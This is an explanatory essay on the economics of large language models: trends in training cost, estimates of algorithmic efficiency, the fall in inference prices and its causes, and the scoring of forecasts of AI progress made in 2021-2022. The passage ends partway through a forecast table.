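The newcomers include MosaicML, Bloomberg, Inflection, xAI and Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and DeepSeek, Baichuan and 01.AI in China. This list is far from complete and already has nine names, so the forecast of 20 was probably about right or too low. The forecast's reasoning was less accurate. The threefold saving was overstated, and after ChatGPT's release, investors put so much money into language models that several newcomers could have paid GPT-3's original price.

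### The rising cost of the best models

The cost of training the most expensive models rose instead. Cottier's team collected 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9.

The team charged each training run for the value its chips lost during the run. Chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar, and after a year a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price. For example, a year-old chip that cost $10,000 would be worth about $7,240, and a run that occupied it for 90 days would use up about $580 of that. The team then added the cost of servers, network equipment and electricity. As a check, it repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices. The resulting costs were about twice as high on average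 but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times per year.

GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the collection. Its cost depends heavily on what one includes:

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Hardware's loss of value during all experiments and training | $90 million |
| The same, plus energy and research staff | roughly $140 million to $190 million |
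| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The third figure follows from the cost shares that Cottier and colleagues give for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of development costs, research staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. Chips accounted for 44% of the cost of an average final training run, other server parts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

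A start-up can avoid the $800 million purchase by renting chips, but it first has to find someone willing to rent it that many. Team size is another obstacle. OpenAI named 25 contributors to GPT-3's development and 284 to GPT-4's.

If it kept growing 2.4 times per year, the cost of the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion around the beginning of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that someone would spend close to that amount on a single run that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost close to $500 million to train. The trend gives about $300 million for that date, though some of the difference may come from how the costs were estimated. The leading companies no longer publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders cannot confirm whether training the latest models cost more than $1 billion.

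### How Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress

MPT-30B needed less compute than GPT-3, but one comparison is weak evidence of the general pace of improvement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The data included each model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, its publication date and how well it predicted standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles.

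They began with the Chinchilla formula, which gives a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D, and assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a × years), D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference date, and N_eff and D_eff are the effective size and the effective amount of text. If two models have the same N and D but the later one predicts text better, the formula attributes the difference to progress, through the growth rates a and b. (The team left out the constant E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because its data could not determine it well.)

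Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two kinds of progress multiply. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective size and effective text double, effective compute doubles in

T = 1 ÷ (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

For instance, doubling times of 24 and 12 months would give a T of 8 months. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the model by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Their preferred version put T at 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3. At 8.4 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by about 63% each year.

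Ho and colleagues warned against extending this rate over long periods. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but they never directly observed a gain that large between two models. They could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and they did not cover gains made after the original training, such as those from instruction tuning or chain-of-thought prompting. They also found that larger training runs accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance, more than better methods did.

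GPT-3 offers a rough test of the rate. By February 2023, 33 months after its presentation, the compute needed to match it should have fallen to a fifteenth of the original amount, or to a fifth at the slow end of the range. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which surpassed GPT-3 that month, took a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had prioritized a low running cost over a low training cost. But MPT-30B, released four months later, needed even more compute than LLaMA.

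### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer a possible explanation. They looked for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with and without innovations such as better optimisers and new ways of encoding word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the dominant type of network before 2017. This is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings, because some of the improvements overlap.

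The team then compared the LSTM with the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that GPT-3 and its successors use. It trained both in several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. The transformer's saving in compute grew with the quality that both had to reach. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at a modest target and about a twenty-ninth at a harder one.

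Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the researchers arrived at the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 times |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain if every doubling counts equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a budget for small experiments, the total gain is only about 20-fold. The team concluded that better methods have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small budgets.

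Extending the trends this far is risky. The largest transformer in the experiments would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter, and the results for 2023 assume the trends hold at about 100,000 times that compute. Tuning the LSTM differently might also narrow the gap. When the researchers varied the measured difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test the effect of training data, which may explain some of the remaining difference from Ho's figure.

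If they are right, the cost of matching GPT-3 is unlikely to have fallen as fast as the decade's average. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so it already had the largest improvement. The only other big change, Chinchilla's rebalancing, came later, and by the corrected formula it saves about 39% of the compute for a model of GPT-3's size.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. One of their examples is a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. An annual rate of algorithmic improvement is therefore incomplete without the starting model and the size of the budget.

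Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The paper combines one estimate for running models with three for training them, and gets a central gain of about 2.5 times per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs help the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. Cheaper chips and better methods have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

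Pilz and colleagues give the example of a leading company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the leader becomes able to do so, then the mid-sized company and finally the individual. By then the leader is still ahead, because its models can do things that the other two cannot afford. Dangerous abilities will spread in the same way, so Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time before an ability spreads to test for it and prepare defences.

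Leading developers also have growing budgets and are increasingly secretive about their methods, as OpenAI was with GPT-4. But a company that releases its model's weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, gives others a model they could not have trained themselves.

The argument has an exception for tasks with a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a larger budget is of little use there. Whether language models have such a ceiling is the main point of disagreement with Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4 times per year and methods that improve 2.8 times. With their version of the scaling law, the difference in loss after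 t years is

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t)).

The gap rises to 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten and 0.03 after fifteen, even though the leader is by then spending almost 200 million times as much. Each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less, so the leader eventually has little room left to improve.

A small difference in loss can still matter. Pilz and colleagues name stock trading and lawsuits as areas where a slight advantage can decide who wins. *Meek Models* also assumes that better methods help every budget equally, which conflicts with the experiments on LSTMs and transformers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson were also on the team that ran those experiments. If small budgets gain less, convergence takes longer or may not happen.

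The choice of measure affects the answer too. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a score such as the share of questions answered correctly has a maximum, so weaker models eventually catch up on it however fast the best ones improve. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no maximum.

### DeepSeek-V3 and nanochat

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for its model V3. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. V3 scored slightly higher than the original GPT-4 on MMLU, and many commentators took the figure as proof that American companies were wasting money.

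DeepSeek's report stated that the figure covered only the official training run. It excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data, as well as salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The fair comparison for $5.6 million is the rental cost of GPT-4's final run, which would be around $80 million if the usual ratio between Cottier's two methods holds.

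The cost fell by a factor of about 14 in the 21 months between the two releases. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 per year and methods improve at Ho's central rate, the expected drop is a factor of ten. DeepSeek's result was a little better than that trend, assuming that similar MMLU scores mean similar quality. Part of the saving came from a mixture of experts, in which V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the factor-of-six rule, training V3 still took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3.

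In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from scratch, including the base model, which Alpaca's $600 did not cover. The basic version takes four hours to train on eight rented H100 chips and costs about $100. The resulting chatbot can hold a simple conversation and write a short poem, but it makes many mistakes, and Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a kindergartner.

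In January 2026 Karpathy used an improved version to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests. The training took about three hours and cost $73. He estimated that OpenAI had paid about $43,000, so the price had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 per year. If chips accounted for a factor of 1.4 per year, better methods accounted for about 1.8, halving the compute required every 14 months. That is near the slow end of Ho's range, as one would expect if small models gain less from new methods than large ones.

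## The price of using a model since 2022

The price of using a language model has fallen much faster than the cost of training one. In September 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3. By December 2023 customers could use a model with the same MMLU score for $0.20, a hundredfold fall in 15 months. Training a model of GPT-3's quality had become only about ten times cheaper in three years.

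### A price series at fixed quality

These prices come from a table by Epoch AI, which combined price lists with test scores. Most companies charge separately for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and output tokens, which make up the answer. Output costs more because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Epoch AI merges the two prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token:

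blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

The first GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Assuming three input tokens for every output token, the average price was (3 × 30 + 60) ÷ 4 = $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-3 had a single price for input and output. Few customers match the assumed ratio exactly. Someone who uses a model to summarise long reports pays close to the input price, while someone who uses it to write stories pays close to the output price.

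To hold quality fixed, Epoch AI picks a test score and goes through the models in order of release. A model enters the series if it reaches the score and costs less than every earlier model that did.

| Score to match on MMLU | Date | Cheapest model | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 43.9% | November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
| | September 2022 | GPT-3 | $20.00 |
| | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
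| | July 2023 | Llama 2 13B Chat | $0.56 |
| | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 |
| | October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |
| GPT-4's 86% | March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| | November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| | May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| | February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The decline was uneven. The price of achieving GPT-3's score fell by a factor of about 40 per year between September 2022 and December 2023, but only by a factor of three in total over the next ten months. From 2021 to 2024, the average decline was about tenfold per year. The price of achieving GPT-4's score fell 208-fold in just under two years, or about 17-fold per year.

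The series sets only a minimum score, so the models in it can differ in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% in Epoch AI's table and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 45%, so a customer who switched from the first to the second in July 2023 saved money but got a weaker model. For customers who needed the quality of GPT-3.5, the price fell less, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.76 for the largest Llama 2 a year later.

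A few entries in the table also look wrong. Epoch AI lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at $3.25 in June 2023 and $0.75 in November, a cut of 77%. OpenAI's price list from that November gives blended prices of $1.63 for the older standard version and $1.25 for the new one, a cut of 23%. The $3.25 figure matches the price of a version for longer texts, and $0.75 is also the price Epoch AI lists for the January 2024 version. Neither entry affects the two series above, but Epoch AI uses both in its estimates for programming and mathematics.

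### The events behind the falls

OpenAI made its first big price cut on 1 September 2022, from $60 to $20 per million tokens (OpenAI, 2022). Its models had become cheaper to run, but it also had a new competitor. According to The Decoder, a company called Eteria was offering BLOOM, an open multilingual model released that summer, for $40 per million tokens, two thirds of OpenAI's old price and twice its new one.

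The tenfold cut came on 1 March 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that "system-wide optimizations" had lowered the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December, and that it was passing on the saving. The programmer Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2023), had expected the new model to cost twice as much as GPT-3, because customers thought it much better. At the new price, the $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT would have bought 10 million tokens, far more than most people could use by typing. Developers could switch to the new model with almost no work.

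Woolf said OpenAI might be selling at a loss to keep customers away from Google and Anthropic. Later evidence makes this less likely. In December 2023, after OpenAI had lowered the price again, SemiAnalysis analysts Patel and Nishball judged that it was earning strong margins on the model. They also thought the model was cheaper to run than one that uses about 13 billion parameters per token. If so, OpenAI had probably made it much smaller than GPT-3 as well as running it more efficiently.

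Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The licence mattered more to prices than the model's quality did. Companies could use the first LLaMA only for research, but they could build Llama 2 into products and sell access to it without paying Meta. The main restrictions were that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and that nobody could use the output to improve a rival language model. Any company with suitable chips could now sell access, and because these sellers all offered the same model, they competed mainly on price and speed.

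In September the Paris start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such exceptions. In the company's own tests, it scored 60% on MMLU and beat Llama 2 13B on every test reported, with little more than half the parameters. Mistral 7B never sets a record in the series for GPT-3's score, because the weaker Llama 2 7B was slightly cheaper. The series therefore misses a large improvement for customers who cared about quality.

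OpenAI cut the price of its best model on 6 November 2023 with GPT-4 Turbo, which cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output. It could also handle 128,000 tokens at once, more than 300 pages of text, compared with about 8,000 tokens for the standard GPT-4.

Mistral's next model, Mixtral, came out in December and started a price war. It scored about as high as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and its licence again let anyone sell access. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Inference Race To The Bottom*, recorded new offers every few hours:

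| Seller and model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| Mistral, Mixtral | $0.65 | $1.96 | $0.98 |
| Fireworks.ai, Mixtral | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.70 |
| Perplexity, Mixtral | $0.14 | $0.56 | $0.25 |
| Together, Mixtral | free | $0.60 | $0.15 |

Another host, Deepinfra, then charged $0.27 for output. The marketplace OpenRouter offered the model for free, but with limits so strict that customers could barely test it.

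### From a chip's hourly price to a price per million tokens

A host's main expense is the chips, so its cost depends on how many tokens they produce in an hour:

cost per million tokens = number of chips × hourly price per chip ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Running Llama 2 13B for one user on an A100 chip rented at $2 an hour costs about $7.20 per million tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 26 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them from memory for each new token. Its memory delivers about 2,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read the weights 77 times, so the chip produces 77 tokens per second, or 277,000 an hour.

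The chip spends most of that time waiting for data. Batching uses the waiting time by serving many users at once: the chip reads the weights once and computes the next token for every conversation in the batch. It also has to read some stored data about each conversation, called the key-value cache, so that it does not recompute the earlier text. For Llama 2 13B the cache takes up about 0.8 megabytes per token. With 32 conversations of 500 tokens each, the chip reads

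26 GB of weights + 13 GB of cache = 39 GB

for each round. It manages 51 rounds per second, and each round produces 32 tokens. The total is about 1,640 tokens per second, and the cost falls to $0.34 per million, a twenty-first of the cost with one user. Each user now gets 51 tokens per second instead of 77. These figures assume that the chip runs at its peak memory speed and is always busy, so real costs are higher. Input tokens are cheaper than this, however, and Epoch AI's blended price for Llama 2 13B in December 2023 was $0.35.

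Batching favours companies with many customers, because a small host rarely has 32 requests waiting at the same moment. Patel and Nishball attributed OpenAI's margins mainly to its large batches. The saving comes with slower answers for customers. When SemiAnalysis later tested DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia and AMD chips, larger batches again lowered the cost per token and lengthened the wait.

Memory limits the size of a batch. An 80-gigabyte chip loaded with the weights of Llama 2 13B has 54 gigabytes left for caches. Older software reserved enough space for each conversation to reach the model's maximum length of 4,096 tokens, which takes about 3.4 gigabytes, so only 16 conversations fitted, even if most were short. In June 2023 a Berkeley team that included several of Vicuna's developers released vLLM, a free program that divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as a conversation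 grows. The team found that earlier systems had used only 20 to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens. With vLLM, the same chips handled two to four times as many requests without making users wait longer.

The hourly price of a chip also depends on who owns it. Goedecke, in *AI inference is obviously profitable*, estimates the cost of running a 70-billion-parameter model on four A100s that produce 2 million tokens an hour. Electricity and cooling cost about $0.26 an hour. The chips cost $80,000 to buy, or about $1.83 an hour over five years of constant use. Together this makes

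($0.26 + $1.83) ÷ 2 = $1.04 per million tokens.

A company that rented the four chips at $2 an hour each would pay $4 per million tokens. Goedecke's estimate of $1 also leaves out staff, idle hours and the rest of the server, so it is close to a minimum for that model and those chips.

### Why the same quality became cheaper

Smaller models account for most of the hundredfold fall in price between September 2022 and December 2023. Llama 2 7B scored slightly higher than GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many parameters. If cost is proportional to size, this leaves a factor of four to explain. Chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 per year contribute a factor of 1.5 over 15 months, and the remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from better software and lower profit margins. The calculation is rough because batch sizes also affect cost, but no plausible correction would make chips the main cause.

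Llama 2 7B made up for its small size with even longer training than the first LLaMA models, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 300 per parameter.

Mixtral reduced computation in a different way. Each layer has eight alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small selector sends every token through two of them. The model therefore uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token. It still needs memory for all 47 billion, and Patel and Nishball pointed out that batching helps it less than it helps an ordinary model. The tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chip still reads nearly all the weights, and the design reduces memory traffic much less than it reduces arithmetic.

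Speculative decoding, which some Mixtral hosts seemed to use, reduces memory traffic instead. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model reads its weights once to check them all, so it produces several tokens per reading when the draft is right. This works best for predictable text and again helps a mixture of experts less, because the drafted tokens go to different experts.

Hosts also stored model weights with fewer bits. Patel and Nishball found that some of the cheapest hosts did this carelessly, so their versions of Mixtral gave worse answers than the original. Price lists use the same name for both, so part of the fall in price reflects an unmeasured loss of quality.

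An older chip can run a model for less than a newer one. In late 2023, two A100s ran Mixtral at a lower cost than two of the newer H100s because they offered about 32% more memory speed per dollar. The choice of chip still affected cost in July 2026. For one type of request, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200 NVL72 system. An AMD chip could not reach the required speed.

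Competition determined how much of these savings reached customers. Patel and Nishball reported that five companies besides OpenAI had models that beat GPT-3.5 on various tests by December 2023, and they expected five more companies to follow within months. Only OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-4, so the price of that level of performance stayed at $15 until May 2024. In a study of posted prices from 2020 to 2026, the economist Mingdeng Du dates the strongest break in the price trend to that month, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek had just begun selling its V2 model for $0.14 per million input tokens.

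### Why the estimates range from 1.2 to 900 times a year

Published rates of decline differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions. A fall of 71% per year leaves 29% of the price, so it is the same as a factor of 1 ÷ 0.29 = 3.4. Converted in this way, the main estimates are:

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
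| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a whole test run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | list prices adjusted for quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Du | posted prices of cheap models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | average price actually paid | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.2 times |

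Epoch AI's highest rate is an extrapolation. It appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of very hard science questions. Across the four models in that series, the price fell by a factor of 62, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. A line fitted to the four prices and extended to a full year gives a fall by a factor of about 900. The lowest rate, a factor of nine per year, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score and is based on a year and a half of prices.

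The choice of test matters as much as the period. In mid-December 2024 the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $0.12, while the cheapest match on MMLU in Epoch AI's table cost $2.19. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond was easy to match because it was only 33%, and guessing gives 25%. Small models also catch up more easily in reasoning than in the broad factual knowledge that MMLU requires. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the cheap models look better than they are.

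Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured something closer to a customer's bill. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a test by the prices at the time, which gives the cost of the whole run. Then they fitted the equation

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time,

where β₂ shows how quickly cost falls when performance stays the same. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Cost fell 5.3 times per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 times on practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the estimate was 4.7 times, but with only 13 data points the 90% range ran from 0.7 to 32, which includes no fall at all.

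The researchers say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they priced whole runs, studied a later period and had many more models for each test. The first reason is convincing for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI left reasoning models out for this reason. For the other models, it found that the price per token and the cost of running the tests had fallen at similar rates. The largest difference was between rates of 400 and 200 times per year.

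The later period is a weaker explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices fell unusually fast in the technology's first years, but when Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times per year. Either the decline slowed sharply after February 2025, when Epoch AI's data end, or the methods differ in another way. For example, Epoch AI starts each series with a model that has just set a record, when a company can charge the most for it. *The Price of Progress* also finds that prices fell faster at the top, by 31 times per year for the best group of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 times for the lowest.

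Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of better methods on prices from the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition. They assumed that the price of an open-weight model stays close to the cost of running it, because anyone can host one. On the two tests with enough data, the cost of using open-weight models fell by factors of 4.6 and 4.7 per year. Dividing out a 30% annual fall in the cost of computation leaves factors of 3.2 and 3.3. They call this remaining decline algorithmic progress, but it includes everything except chips and competition, such as better training data and mixtures of experts.

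The estimate of three depends on which models are counted. When all open-weight models are included instead of only the best-value ones, the factor drops to 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which means no progress, and to 1.9 on the other test. The researchers attribute this to many developers aiming for speed or for skills that these tests do not measure. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which used a different test and prices from mid-2025, put the rate for open models at between 3 and 12 times per year, depending on the method. It also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so a blend with three parts input overstates the fall for people who mainly need long answers.

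Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used data from OpenRouter, where developers can switch between models from nearly every company. Their index adjusts list prices for capability, speed, maximum text length and other features, and weights each model by its use. It fell by 71% per year, or a factor of about 3.4. That is much slower than the fall Epoch AI found, because customers rarely choose the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. It is close to the 3.8 times per year that *The Price of Progress* reports for GPQA Diamond when it, too, covers the whole market.

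Posted prices, not adjusted for quality, fall even more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that cheap models halve in price every 1.1 years and finds almost no trend for flagship models. Time explains only 19% of the price variation among the cheap models and 3% among the flagships. Du defines flagships partly by a price above $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship that becomes cheap enough moves into another group, and the flagship trend no longer includes its price drop.

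The best-supported estimate is that the lowest price for a fixed level of quality fell by a factor of five to ten per year in 2024 and 2025. The hundredfold fall of 2022 and 2023 was faster, but it began when OpenAI had few competitors and was selling a model far larger than it needed to be for its quality.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

The price of a given quality fell by 71% per year, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by only 17% because they spent most of the savings on better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies. Its price seldom changes in that time. List prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations, so nearly all of the fall in the price of a given quality came from new models.

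One exception came in June 2025, when OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Willison noted that the cut applied to "the very same model" and that an OpenAI employee credited optimisation work by the company's engineers.

Newer models also use more tokens. A 500-token answer from the original GPT-4 cost 3 cents in output. At o3's reduced price, each output token is 7.5 times cheaper, but if the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a harder question, the output costs 16 cents. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

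The cost of using the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running a test on the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year, depending on the test. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant, so roughly half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer longer.

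Above all, people use the models far more. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. By then, most of its largest applications were coding programs and other agents that work through many steps. A 17% annual fall lowers the average price by about 40% over that period, which is tiny compared with a roughly 14,000-fold increase in volume. Much of this growth came from new customers, and OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers, so its traffic is a poor guide to a typical company's bill. But a company that replaces a chatbot with agents can easily use a hundred times as many tokens, and a tenfold fall in price would not offset that.

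### Whether prices below cost distort the series

Patel and Nishball concluded that every company hosting Mixtral in December 2023 was losing money. Mistral would barely have covered its costs at $0.98 even if two H100 chips, at $1.95 an hour each, were busy around the clock. Hosts charging $0.15 to $0.25 recovered perhaps a quarter of the cost or less and covered the rest with investors' money.

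The price war did not affect Epoch AI's MMLU series, because the table has no MMLU entry for Mixtral. For open-weight models, Epoch AI uses the median price among hosts, so one host selling at a loss has little effect, but a general price war would still lower the median. If the true cost of running Llama 2 7B in December 2023 had been $0.40, twice its price, the fall since September 2022 would have been 50-fold instead of a hundredfold, or 23 times per year instead of 40. That distortion would be noticeable but much smaller than the trend.

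High initial profit margins may also have exaggerated the fall in price. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, so the model needs several chips. Eight A100s rented at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour, which 222 tokens per second would cover at $20 per million tokens. At peak memory speed, the chips could reach that rate by serving five users at once. OpenAI's actual costs are unknown, and chips were more expensive to rent in 2022, but a company with tens of thousands of developers as customers could presumably fill larger batches. Competition probably caused part of the fall after 2022 by cutting profit margins, which can happen only once.

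Temporary offers are another problem. Zhang and colleagues found that two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after customers adopted them. Weighted by use, the prices of models already on sale rose by about 11% per year. Epoch AI's method records only new lows, so a promotional price stays in the series after the offer ends. Gundlach and colleagues removed free offers from their data, but they used the lowest price among all hosts, so a single company selling at a loss could distort their results more than Epoch AI's.

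By 2026 most API sales seem to have been profitable. Goedecke compares the estimated cost of about $1 per million tokens with the $4.50 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, though nobody outside the company knows its size. The price of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro is better evidence. Competing hosts, which had no training costs to recover and little reason to keep selling at a loss, sold its output for about $0.87 per million tokens.

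Goedecke estimates that using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code through the API would cost ten times as much as using it with a monthly subscription. None of the price series includes subscriptions, so any losses providers make on them do not affect the measured decline in prices.

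## Forecasts of AI progress made in 2021 and 2022, and how they turned out

Most people who made numerical forecasts in 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI progress, at least on tests of language and mathematics. Their forecasts are valuable evidence because they wrote them down in advance, with dates and probabilities, whereas most accounts of who predicted ChatGPT were written after it succeeded. But forecasters also overestimated some things, including the growth of computing power, and many forecasts for 2025 were close.

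### How to score a forecast

A careful forecast of a test score is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the possible scores, with more on the scores that seem more likely. Half of the probability lies below the median. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the regions outside it are the tails. Forecasters who judge their own uncertainty correctly should see one result in ten fall in a tail.

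A result's percentile is the probability the forecaster gave to lower results. A result at the 41st percentile is a little lower than expected, while one at the 99th is so high that the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything higher. A single result in a tail is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because unlikely things do happen. But over many questions, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near the top, the forecaster is underestimating the results.

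This test does not reward precision, since a forecaster can pass it with very wide, uninformative distributions. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, therefore uses a logarithmic score. It compares the forecast with a uniform distribution, which treats every possible value as equally likely:

log score = log₂(forecast's density at the result ÷ uniform density)

For a test score between 0 and 100%, a uniform distribution assigns a 1% probability to each percentage point. A forecaster who assigned 4% to the point where the result landed scores log₂ 4 = 2, and one who assigned 0.25% scores log₂ 0.25 = −2. The penalty grows without limit as the assigned probability approaches zero.

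The rule also makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance, and the score is simply the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of

0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.88,

while exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group had helped to create MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published scores on four tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One test required a program to recognise actions in short videos, and another required it to classify small photographs subtly altered to mislead it, known as adversarial images.

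| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
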